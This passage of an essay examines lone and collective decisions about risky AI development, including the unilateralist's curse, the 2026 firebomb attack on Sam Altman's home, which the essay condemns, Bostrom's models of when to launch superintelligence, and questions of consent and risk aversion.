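Scientists have managed this kind of restraint at least once. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. But the pause lasted less than a year, and unlike with AI, no companies worth trillions of dollars depended on the outcome.

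### Ten gambles at once

People acting separately can also cause a disaster even if none of them misjudges the risk, as in the earlier example of developers who each had an 80 percent chance of handling dangerous AI safely. Suppose ten developers each take an independent gamble with a 10 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI, and all of them know the exact risk. There is a 65 percent chance that at least one gamble fails (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

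A developer deciding whether to be the tenth to gamble can make its gamble look almost harmless. If nine others are gambling anyway, the baseline risk is already 61 percent, and a tenth gamble raises it by less than 4 points. But each of the other nine can say the same about its own gamble. Together, their gambles create the high baseline that each developer uses as an excuse to continue.

A single failure here ruins everyone, so the small chances of failure add up, as the small chances of success did with the ten bounded bets.

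The calculation leaves out what people might gain from having several developers. More projects mean more chances that one company will solve alignment and share the solution, or find evidence of danger convincing enough to make the rest change course. Whether that outweighs the extra risk depends largely on whether a safe AI could protect people from a dangerous one built a few months later. If attack is much easier than defence, an early success would help little, because a single failure elsewhere could still be irreversible.

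In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research organisation Forethought guesses that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power, though Forethought is very uncertain. Making each gamble safer could reduce the total risk as much as merging would. Ten developers with a 1 percent risk each are about as dangerous together as one developer with a 10 percent risk. But someone would have to hold all ten to that standard, and a developer acting alone can hold only itself to it.

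### Lone action that went well

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history gives little support to the principle of conformity. It cites people who did a great deal of good by acting on their own judgment. For example, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack in 1983, and Oskar Schindler, a German factory owner, protected Jewish workers from the Nazis. Ignaz Semmelweis urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman led people out of slavery.

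Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They say it is "not at all clear" that following their principle in the past would have done more good than harm. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought it wrong to leak them, so if Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept quiet.

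One of their replies is that people may remember the lone successes better than the lone failures. Another is that people have usually been too obedient, and the curse may have helped by pushing them the other way. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* answers that friends, employers and governments still punish dissent, and that a general rule of deference would add to the pressure to conform. Instead of such a rule, it recommends arguing about the specific harm an action might do.

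The specific harm each of these people risked helps explain why they seem right to have acted, since most of their gambles were close to bounded bets. Schindler and Tubman mostly risked their own lives, for people who wanted their help. Other doctors could test handwashing and give it up if it failed. Petrov's decision was more dangerous, because a real attack would have gone unreported for a while, but he was refusing to help start a nuclear war.

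In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin had about a dozen European rabbits shipped to Australia for hunting. He reportedly said that a few "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other landowners could have imported rabbits, and only one had to think it was a good idea for this damage to occur.

Bostrom and colleagues' model also assumes that everyone who could act wants what is best for all. Ellsberg's colleagues may have stayed silent for other reasons, because some of them had worked on the policies the documents exposed. If the people who object to an action are protecting themselves, their objections are weaker evidence that it is harmful. Similarly, when an AI company employee discovers that managers have hidden a safety problem, the managers' opinion that nobody should report it deserves little weight.

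Some readers of the post replied that modern technology makes past experience a poor guide, since a lone inventor could once affect only when something happened but can now do irreversible harm to the whole world. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same. One reader advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which lets people disagree freely before they decide together on anything dangerous. This seems right for a plan that could end in extinction, but the case for it is much weaker when the worst result is that a dissenter is embarrassed.

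### Resigning and speaking out

A worried person can do many lawful things alone that put nobody else at much risk. Resigning is the clearest case. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he withdrew his own work and explained why, and everyone else remained free to disagree with him. If he had misjudged the danger, the harm would have fallen mostly on him.

One resignation may achieve very little. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the threat of a German atomic bomb, and the project carried on without him. If only the most careful employees resign, a company may also become less careful. Still, the loss from a resignation is limited, and resigning may persuade others to take the problem seriously.

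Whistleblowing needs more care, because nobody can take back a disclosure. If an employee tells a regulator or the press that a company skipped its safety tests, other people can check the claim and decide how to respond, so a mistake does limited damage. But if the employee publishes a method for building more dangerous AI, everyone has to live with the result. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar decision. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

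Coercion differs in kind from whistleblowing, because someone who uses violence or threats tries to get a result regardless of what other people think, while a whistleblower gives them a reason to change their minds. A company that plans to shut down its rivals by force is also using coercion, which is part of Critch's objection to companies holding such powers. An individual who attacks people over AI lacks even the little accountability that a company has.

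### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:30 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to an outside gate but injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas later that morning at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside.

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists state charges of arson and several explosives offences. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10.

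Prosecutors allege that a man travelled to San Francisco to kill OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document that argued against AI, called for killing AI executives and investors, and admitted an attempt on Altman's life. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reports that the alleged motive was fear that AI would cause human extinction.

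He entered that plea in May. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who might have helped him. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and is now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court heard in July that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution, but that the defence wasn't seeking it then. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. The defendant is presumed innocent unless convicted.

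AI safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, said the suspect had never held a role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous".

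Hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child. He hoped it might dissuade the next person from attacking their home, "no matter what they think about me", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

If the defence is right about the psychosis, we can learn little from the case about how a high estimate of doom affects people who are well. But the case does fit the pattern of the unilateralist's curse. Millions of people have now heard that AI might kill everyone. Nearly all of those who believe it would never hurt anybody, but one person who is willing to is enough to cause harm.

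In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published after the attack, Yudkowsky rejects some people's view that warnings of extinction are themselves an incitement. He accepts that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to behave, and says they do. But somebody in any large audience will eventually do something terrible, and he thinks people can't stop discussing a danger to everyone because of what that person might do. This seems fair, as long as those who give the warnings reject violence as clearly as they describe the danger.

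### Why lone violence would not stop AI

Yudkowsky's main argument in the essay is that stopping one company or researcher would leave the overall course of AI unchanged, because the industry can easily replace people. If the head of one laboratory tried to close it, the owners would appoint someone else, or the researchers would move to another company. No single person holds the missing piece of knowledge, so if one researcher doesn't find it, another will a few months later.

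He contrasts this with causes in which every small success helps. A campaigner who stops one coal power plant has kept some carbon dioxide out of the air, even if every other plant stays open. But stopping 5 percent of superintelligence research, he argues, would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5 percent of the people.

Being more certain of doom doesn't change this. Yudkowsky asks how sure a parent must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies, and answers that it doesn't matter, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". A higher baseline risk strengthens premise 1 of the general argument, but the plan still fails on premise 4.

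Yudkowsky accepts some uses of force. The treaty he wants would need governments to enforce it, by military means as a last resort. He argues that lawful force differs from an individual's violence because people can predict it and avoid it. In a well-run country, only a few authorities threaten force, and people can stay safe by learning and following their rules, but nobody can learn the rules of every stranger who might attack them. A law can also apply to every developer at once, which no attacker can achieve. He says he wants Altman to face the same law as everyone else and to have no other violence to fear.

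His precedent is the response to nuclear weapons. In the 1940s many people expected every country to build them and a terrible war to follow. They responded by building international agreements that slowed the spread of the weapons, rather than by attacking the owners of uranium mines. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on parts of this despite hating each other. One reader pointed out that this happened only after the bombing of Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, so the precedent may mean that governments cooperate only after something frightens them.

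Another reader disputed the distinction between governments and everyone else. Governments can also be arbitrary and violent, and the English Parliament fought Charles I on the grounds that he was the one breaking the rules. This is a reasonable objection to treating whatever a government does as lawful, but it doesn't support the case for a lone attacker, who has no parliament behind them and no public rules to follow.

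Yudkowsky also notes that some supporters of faster AI development taunt their opponents for not being violent. He thinks they do this because they expect an attack to help their own side. That is a guess about their motives, but he is surely right that an attack makes it harder to win over the politicians and officials whose support a treaty needs.

### Evidence from protest movements

Yudkowsky supports this last point by saying that nonviolent movements statistically achieve their goals more often. The research broadly supports this claim, but less decisively than he suggests.

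*Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of experiments on how people outside a movement react to its methods. In a typical experiment, people read about a real or invented movement that used violent or nonviolent tactics, then said how far they supported it. Nonviolence raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to make the average person who read about a nonviolent movement more supportive than about 60 percent of the comparison group. The estimated effect of violence was −0.04 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.19 to 0.12, so violence could have modestly reduced support or slightly increased it.

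So these experiments give good evidence that nonviolence wins sympathy, but much weaker evidence that violence loses it. They also measure what people say after reading a short text, not whether a government changes its policy. Violence can draw attention to a cause or frighten people into giving in, and these experiments would miss both effects. Researchers may also be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works.

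In later work, Orazani, Wohl and Leidner ran four experiments with 1,836 people in total (*Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*). In the three about invented movements, people were more willing to support violence if they read that the movement had tried nonviolence first and failed. This should worry anyone who relies entirely on public disapproval to discourage attacks, because a desperate person will say they tried everything else. But the movements in these experiments turned to violence themselves, whereas the best-known groups that warn about AI have condemned it.

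Studies of real protests have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Omar Wasow studied how people voted after the American civil rights protests of the 1960s. As the Commons Library's *Protest Movements* summarises his results, places with nonviolent protests tended to vote more for the Democrats, in line with the protesters' aims, while places with more violent protests moved towards the Republicans. Votes matter more than questionnaire answers, but places with violent protests may have differed in other ways too. According to *Do Protests Work?*, a critical review of this literature, the main conclusions are well supported, although one widely used summary overstates the strength of some of the evidence.

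The closest evidence in this research is about crowds and campaigns. None of it is about one person trying to kill an executive for a cause whose leaders condemn it. The evidence gives no good reason to think such an attack would help, and some reason to think it would harm a movement that depends on public trust.

### Is "it would not work" enough?

Several people who agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion were uneasy about how he reached it. They asked whether murder would be acceptable if it would stop AI, since his main objection seemed to be that it wouldn't. Yudkowsky said he hadn't meant that, and pointed to an older essay arguing that human beings shouldn't use good ends to justify terrible means.

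The practical argument also has a gap. As one reader noted, saying that violence doesn't help at all is different from saying that it helps less than peaceful action would. Someone who values even a few weeks' delay could accept nearly everything in the essay and still believe that an attack might achieve that. They would almost certainly be wrong, given how easily companies replace people and how much goodwill an attack destroys. But an argument that depends on their forecasting this correctly is least reliable with the people who most need to be persuaded.

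Yudkowsky's defence is that moral appeals don't reach everybody. He thinks good people already agree that murder is wrong, while someone considering it may listen only to the argument that it would fail. Others in AI safety similarly said that an attempt on Altman's life is evil for the usual reasons, but that this may not persuade anyone planning one. Both the moral and practical arguments are worth giving, because the practical one might stop someone who has already set morality aside but doesn't explain why they were wrong to do so.

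Murder is morally wrong, however likely the killer thinks catastrophe is. The victim has a right not to be killed, and doesn't lose it because a stranger has reached a frightening conclusion about the future. People may use force to defend others only against an immediate attack that they have no other way to stop. An attacker who claims to be defending humanity doesn't meet that standard, because running a company, however recklessly, isn't such an attack, and people who think the company is dangerous can campaign, sue, strike and vote.

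People who judge actions by their results have reason to accept a rule against acting alone, without exceptions. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such a rule can be the best one for everybody to follow, even if each person judges outcomes by the common good. If people allow murder whenever the killer is confident enough that it will save the world, the killers will be the most overconfident people in the population. Despair makes this worse, because people in despair tend to misjudge the side effects of breaking moral rules.

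The moral answer may also be the one that most of the public cares about. Dahlum, in *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, surveyed more than 5,000 people in 33 countries in 2019 and found that they supported movements much more strongly when the tactics were nonviolent, mainly because they thought nonviolence was morally right and less because they expected it to work. A group that condemns an attack only as bad strategy therefore leaves out the reason its audience is most likely to share.

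## Whose lives are staked and who may decide

A company that builds superintelligence also risks the lives of strangers, although it acts lawfully and hopes to benefit them. Whether that gamble looks good depends heavily on whether one considers humanity as a whole or the people alive now. Without advanced AI, humanity would probably survive for a very long time, but nearly everyone now alive would die within a century.

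### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if only people alive today count. He compares developing AI to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease will, and if it succeeds the patient gains many healthy years.

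His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Let L be the years a person can expect to live without it, M the years they can expect if it succeeds, and x the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x)M > L, or x < 1 − L/M

Bostrom sets L at 40, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For M, he supposes that a superintelligence could cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. The limit on x is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

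This would hold even if governments could reliably ban superintelligence forever, since people would still die of old age under the ban.

The 97 percent limit depends on people living very long lives and valuing every year equally. If success added only 20 years, so that M was 60, the limit would be 33 percent. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the 40 years in Bostrom's model are worth about 18 of today's years and the 1,400 years about 33, so the limit is 44 percent.

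### When to operate

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety research lowers the risk each year, but people go on dying in the meantime. If h is a person's yearly chance of death and r the yearly rate at which research reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(h − 1/M)/(h + r)

If research achieves nothing, r is zero and the formula becomes 1 − L/M again, since h is 1/L. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the formula gives about 19 percent. Someone who starts with a risk of 20 percent should then wait only eight months, and someone who starts at 50 percent should wait about nine years.

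Bostrom then adds three refinements in turn. He discounts future years by 3 percent, assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good, and gives each extra year less weight for people who already expect many.

| Starting risk and yearly reduction | Basic model | With discounting | And a better life | And extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
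| 50%, falling 1% a year | No wait | 29 years | No wait | 4.4 years |
| 50%, not falling | No wait | Never launch | No wait | No wait |
| 80%, falling 10% a year | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

The results in the second and third rows change completely under different assumptions, and reasonable people disagree about which assumptions are right. Bostrom himself advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

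In another model, Bostrom divides the wait into the time before anyone has a system capable of becoming superintelligent and a pause between having it and fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause in the model is often between a few months and a few years.

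If people can also choose how fast to reach that point, they should often hurry. In one scenario the system would arrive in five years by default, and the initial risk is 50 percent. The best plan for existing people is to build it immediately if they can, then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This plan relies on the burst of progress coming when he expects it, and on somebody being able to stop at a safe point. He admits that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves any one of them little time to pause. Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty, distrust any plan that uses a dangerous AI system to help solve alignment.

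Bostrom also models safety tests, which a risky system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk from 15 percent to under 12. In another, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

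He sets aside several large questions, including the interests of future generations and the moral status of digital minds, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push development into military projects or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. A reader replied that most of these describe a pause that fails rather than the drawbacks of one that works. That is true, but a pause is also a gamble, and anyone choosing one has to allow for the ways it could fail.

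### One limit for a person, another for the species

Bostrom's formula also shows how much people's interests differ. The table assumes that research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, and it leaves out discounting and improvements in quality of life. For humanity, h is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI, set here at 0.1 percent, and the table assumes that success ends that danger.

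| Whose survival counts | Yearly chance of death or extinction | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | Close to 0% |
| Humanity | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| The average person, at the current world death rate | 0.8% | 6% |
| The average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% |
| Someone very ill | 10% | 48% |

A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting another year, because a successful launch wouldn't make that year any safer. Someone very ill may not live another year. Bostrom notes this conflict and adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

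The third and fourth rows differ because Bostrom gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, whereas real people with 40 years left mostly die towards the end of that time. He says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of eight billion. His model has more than three times as many deaths in the first year, so it exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. With the actual death rate, someone who starts with a 20 percent risk should wait nearer to ten years than eight months, though a better life after the launch would shorten the wait.

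The gap between 0.9 percent and the figures below it is a problem even if everybody is rational and well informed. A selfish leader would launch at a risk many times higher than humanity as a whole should accept. Better safety techniques could then make extinction more likely. Suppose the risk is 30 percent and a leader will launch once it falls to 19 percent. If a new technique cuts the risk to 15 percent, the leader launches immediately instead of waiting about four years. The technique has done harm if other people could have used those years to stop the launch.

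By the same logic, if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, people would have less reason to hurry into that gamble. Bostrom accepts this, and says that if a treatment cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might then make sense to wait 50 years. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although much depends on it. Bostrom replied that progress has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

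### Future generations and people's own wishes

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew many objections when he posted it on LessWrong. One reader, habryka, argued against counting only the welfare of people alive now. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he said, they would have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if those already alive lived happily.

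Bostrom answered that this perspective may be one part of a more plausible view, but that he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks philosophers can usefully study one part at a time, as he did in earlier papers that gave great weight to future people. He also thinks governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared about everyone who might ever live. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on the present population, and they leave their successors large debts.

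Another participant sided with Bostrom, arguing that people are having fewer children and that, in a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people didn't regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest way. But habryka pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all.

Even modest concern for future generations greatly lengthens the recommended wait before launching AI. One reader recalculated Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from about 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent. In the model, nearly a quarter of the people now alive would die during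 that wait.

Jan Kulveit, another participant, objected that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

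That answer is weak because the wish belongs to the same living people whose interests he is trying to measure. A parent who dies at 80 usually hopes their children will outlive them. If AI kills everyone, that hope is lost too, but the model counts only the years of life that parent and child each lose. It may therefore miss part of the difference between their dying together and their dying 40 years apart.

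Another reader pointed out a consequence of a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also represent the expected share of people who die. The simplest model then gives the same score to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, but the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it would probably leave nobody alive.

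Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people at random differently from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. These replies are fair, but they also limit what the 97 percent figure can justify. A rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a gamble if it matters how people die, who dies, and whether anyone is left.

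### Consent

Doctors take for granted that the patient decides whether to have surgery, and the surgery comparison leaves this out too. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as one of the main influences on his views about AI, complains that Bostrom writes nothing about consent and calls the omission shockingly elitist. Häggström thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

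Kulveit similarly complained that Bostrom treats the timing of the operation as a matter for a social planner. Bostrom denied this, replying that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the risks, and that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He also expects that the people or institutions that decide won't be the most legitimate ones, so he thinks it is useful to ask how others might nudge them.

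In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising bridge and asks the family in the back whether to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, by contrast, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives new AI models might endanger.

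The Manhattan Project is a precedent for risking everyone's lives without asking them. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, and the project went ahead, although the report on the question called further work "highly desirable".

Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2 percent, because humanity faces other dangers that AI might remove. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly below 50 percent.

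In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. Häggström accepts that this rule doesn't transfer well to projects that affect everyone, because nobody could build anything large if every person had a veto. Individual vetoes also can't settle a question where both answers put somebody at risk. A healthy young person could veto the launch of a superintelligence, and someone dying of cancer could veto a ban. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025, he saw no sign of either.

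Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient without consent only because they can't ask in time. Someone who believes the default is hopeless might cite this as a precedent for gambling without public consent, but a company that has years to plan a gamble also has years to put its case to the public. Secrecy is also a poor sign, because if the case is as strong as the gambler thinks, the gambler should be able to persuade at least some of the people who would die if the gamble failed.

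A majority vote wouldn't remove every objection, since the minority would also die if the gamble failed. But it would guard against the unilateralist's curse by taking the decision away from the most optimistic person able to act. It would also help when the person who would otherwise decide stands to gain from a gamble that is bad for everyone else.

### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists have studied this problem in war. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse how hard it is to make leaders act as their citizens wish when the leaders know more about a foreign conflict than the citizens do. A leader who expects to lose office if a war ends badly has a reason to keep fighting, which is known as "gambling for resurrection". If the war turns around, the leader survives politically. If it gets worse, soldiers and taxpayers bear the extra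 losses, while the leader loses only the office they already expected to lose.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders can have this incentive even if nobody hides anything. In their model, a leader cares only about staying in office and needs the support of more than half of a group of n people. The outcome of the conflict, x, runs from 0 for a disaster to 1 for a triumph, and each member of the group supports the leader with probability x. The leader's chance of staying in office is then roughly

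Φ(√n(x − ½))

which is an S-shaped curve. On the lower part of the curve, an improvement in x helps the leader more than an equal setback hurts, so a leader who is doing badly prefers a gamble. On the upper part the reverse is true, so a leader who is doing well plays safe.

Suppose n is 200 and the leader can accept a settlement worth 0.45, which gives the leader about a 24 percent chance of staying in office. The leader can instead try something that is equally likely to produce 0.55 or 0.25. This lowers the country's average outcome to 0.40 but raises the leader's chance of staying in office to 38 percent. The leader gambles because staying in office depends on a high outcome, even though citizens care about the whole range of outcomes.

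Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany in the First World War. By the end of 1916, German political leaders were desperate for a peace that would satisfy their supporters, so they chose unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. The United States did join, and Germany lost.

A failing AI company could be in a similar position. Its managers may describe the default as hopeless when they mean that it is hopeless for the company. Suppose a chief executive values winning the race at 1, life after losing it at 0.7 and death at 0. The company is about to lose for certain, but if it releases a poorly tested model it has a 30 percent chance of winning, provided the model doesn't kill everyone. If c is the added chance of catastrophe, the release is worth

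(1 − c)(0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.79(1 − c)

to the executive, which is more than 0.7 as long as c is below about 11 percent. Members of the public who don't care which company wins get nothing in return for that risk.

The comparison with war is imperfect because an AI catastrophe would kill the executive too, whereas a defeated politician usually survives. The prospect of dying should restrain anyone who takes the danger seriously, so the incentive to gamble is strongest for people who think catastrophe is unlikely or who can hardly imagine life after defeat. It is also stronger for a company that is falling behind than for the leader, and for a government that is losing a war than for one at peace. A losing government might put an untested AI system in charge of weapons for much the same reason that Germany turned to its submarines.

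Sharing the benefits with the loser would reduce the temptation to gamble, as in the race between two states. If life after losing the race were worth 0.9 to the executive instead of 0.7, the release would be attractive only if c were below about 3 percent. Goemans and Fey note that in late 1916 Britain was unwilling to offer Germany terms that might have ended the war and made the submarine gamble unnecessary.

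Outsiders can also look at who would lose if the gamble failed. Someone who asks to risk everyone's lives because the default is hopeless should be able to show that it is hopeless even for people with no stake in the company, the election or the war.

### Risk aversion on other people's behalf

Even an unselfish decision-maker must decide how cautious to be on other people's behalf. Under the usual theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected value. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes. According to *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, she regards a person's attitude to risk as their own judgment about how to pursue their goals.

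In her theory, a chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with values u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the value of an option is

u₁ + w(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + w(p₃)(u₃ − u₂)

If w(p) is p, this is the ordinary expected value. If w(p) is p², the chooser is risk-averse, since a 50 percent chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25 percent.

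In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) gives the example of preferring 30 units of something good for certain to a 50 percent chance of 100 units. Most people think this preference is reasonable, although the gamble is worth 50 units on average. The theory permits it because, with w(p) = p², the 50 percent chance is weighted as 25 percent, which makes the gamble worth only 25 units.

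If survival is all that matters, risk aversion makes no difference to the argument for gambling. An option with survival chance p then has value w(p), which rises with p. Even a very cautious person should choose a 10 percent chance of survival over a 5 percent chance.

Risk aversion can change which option is better once there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a gamble raises the chance of survival from 5 to 10 percent but adds a 1 percent chance of an outcome as far below extinction as survival is above it. If survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble has an expected value of 0.09, against 0.05 for the default. Under the risk weighting w(p) = p², the gamble is worth about −0.01 and the default 0.0025, so someone this risk-averse should refuse the gamble.

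Bostrom's patient could also lose the ordinary years he has left. If he were otherwise certain to live another 40 years, the same weights would lower the highest risk of death he would accept from 97 percent to about 83. If he stood to gain only 20 years, they would lower it from 33 percent to 18. Risk aversion alone therefore doesn't defeat Bostrom's argument, which depends more on how much people value centuries of extra life.

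People may take risks with their own lives that they shouldn't take with somebody else's. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* describes Buchak's view that we should be risk-averse by default when we choose for others. Similarly, a person ordering for a stranger in a restaurant would avoid the very spicy dish, even if they love it and most people might. Pettigrew considers two versions of the idea. In the first, each person should make moral choices using their own attitude to risk. In the second, everyone should use a combined attitude of the people affected, perhaps with extra weight for the cautious. Since most populations are risk-averse on the whole, the second version would make public choices cautious.

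This caution can lead to the disturbing conclusion that preventing extinction is harmful. Pettigrew imagines that humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an extremely long and happy future, and a 1 in 10 million chance of an equally long one full of misery. Preventing extinction raises both chances in proportion. By ordinary expected value this is clearly good, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But suppose w(p) is p to the power of 1.5. The chance of the happy future then counts as only about 1 in 32 million, while the chance of the miserable one counts as slightly more than it really is. The miserable future now outweighs the happy one, and a charity that painlessly ended humanity would look good.

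With weights of this kind, any power above about 1.4 has the same effect. Someone who would take the certain 30 units in Pettigrew's earlier example must have a power above 1.7. So a person with an ordinary dislike of risk, who also adds up happiness and misery as Pettigrew does, should want humanity to end.

Pettigrew doesn't say that anyone should act on this. He expects many people to conclude instead that something is wrong with adding up happiness this way, or with judging actions only by their results, and he leaves the question open. The example also depends on invented odds, and on the assumption that people who prevent extinction can't do much to make misery less likely.

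*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* challenges the idea that respect for people's caution can guide our judgments about the distant future. If a choice affects who will ever exist, some people exist in only some of its possible outcomes. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to combine everyone's risk attitudes in such cases, so we can't defer to the caution of people who may never be born.

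Unlike future people, the eight billion people alive now exist whichever plan somebody chooses, and they can say how much risk they would accept. A decision-maker who claims to gamble on their behalf should use their attitudes to risk instead of his or her own, particularly if the gamble could deprive them of decades of ordinary life or leave them in a state worse than death.
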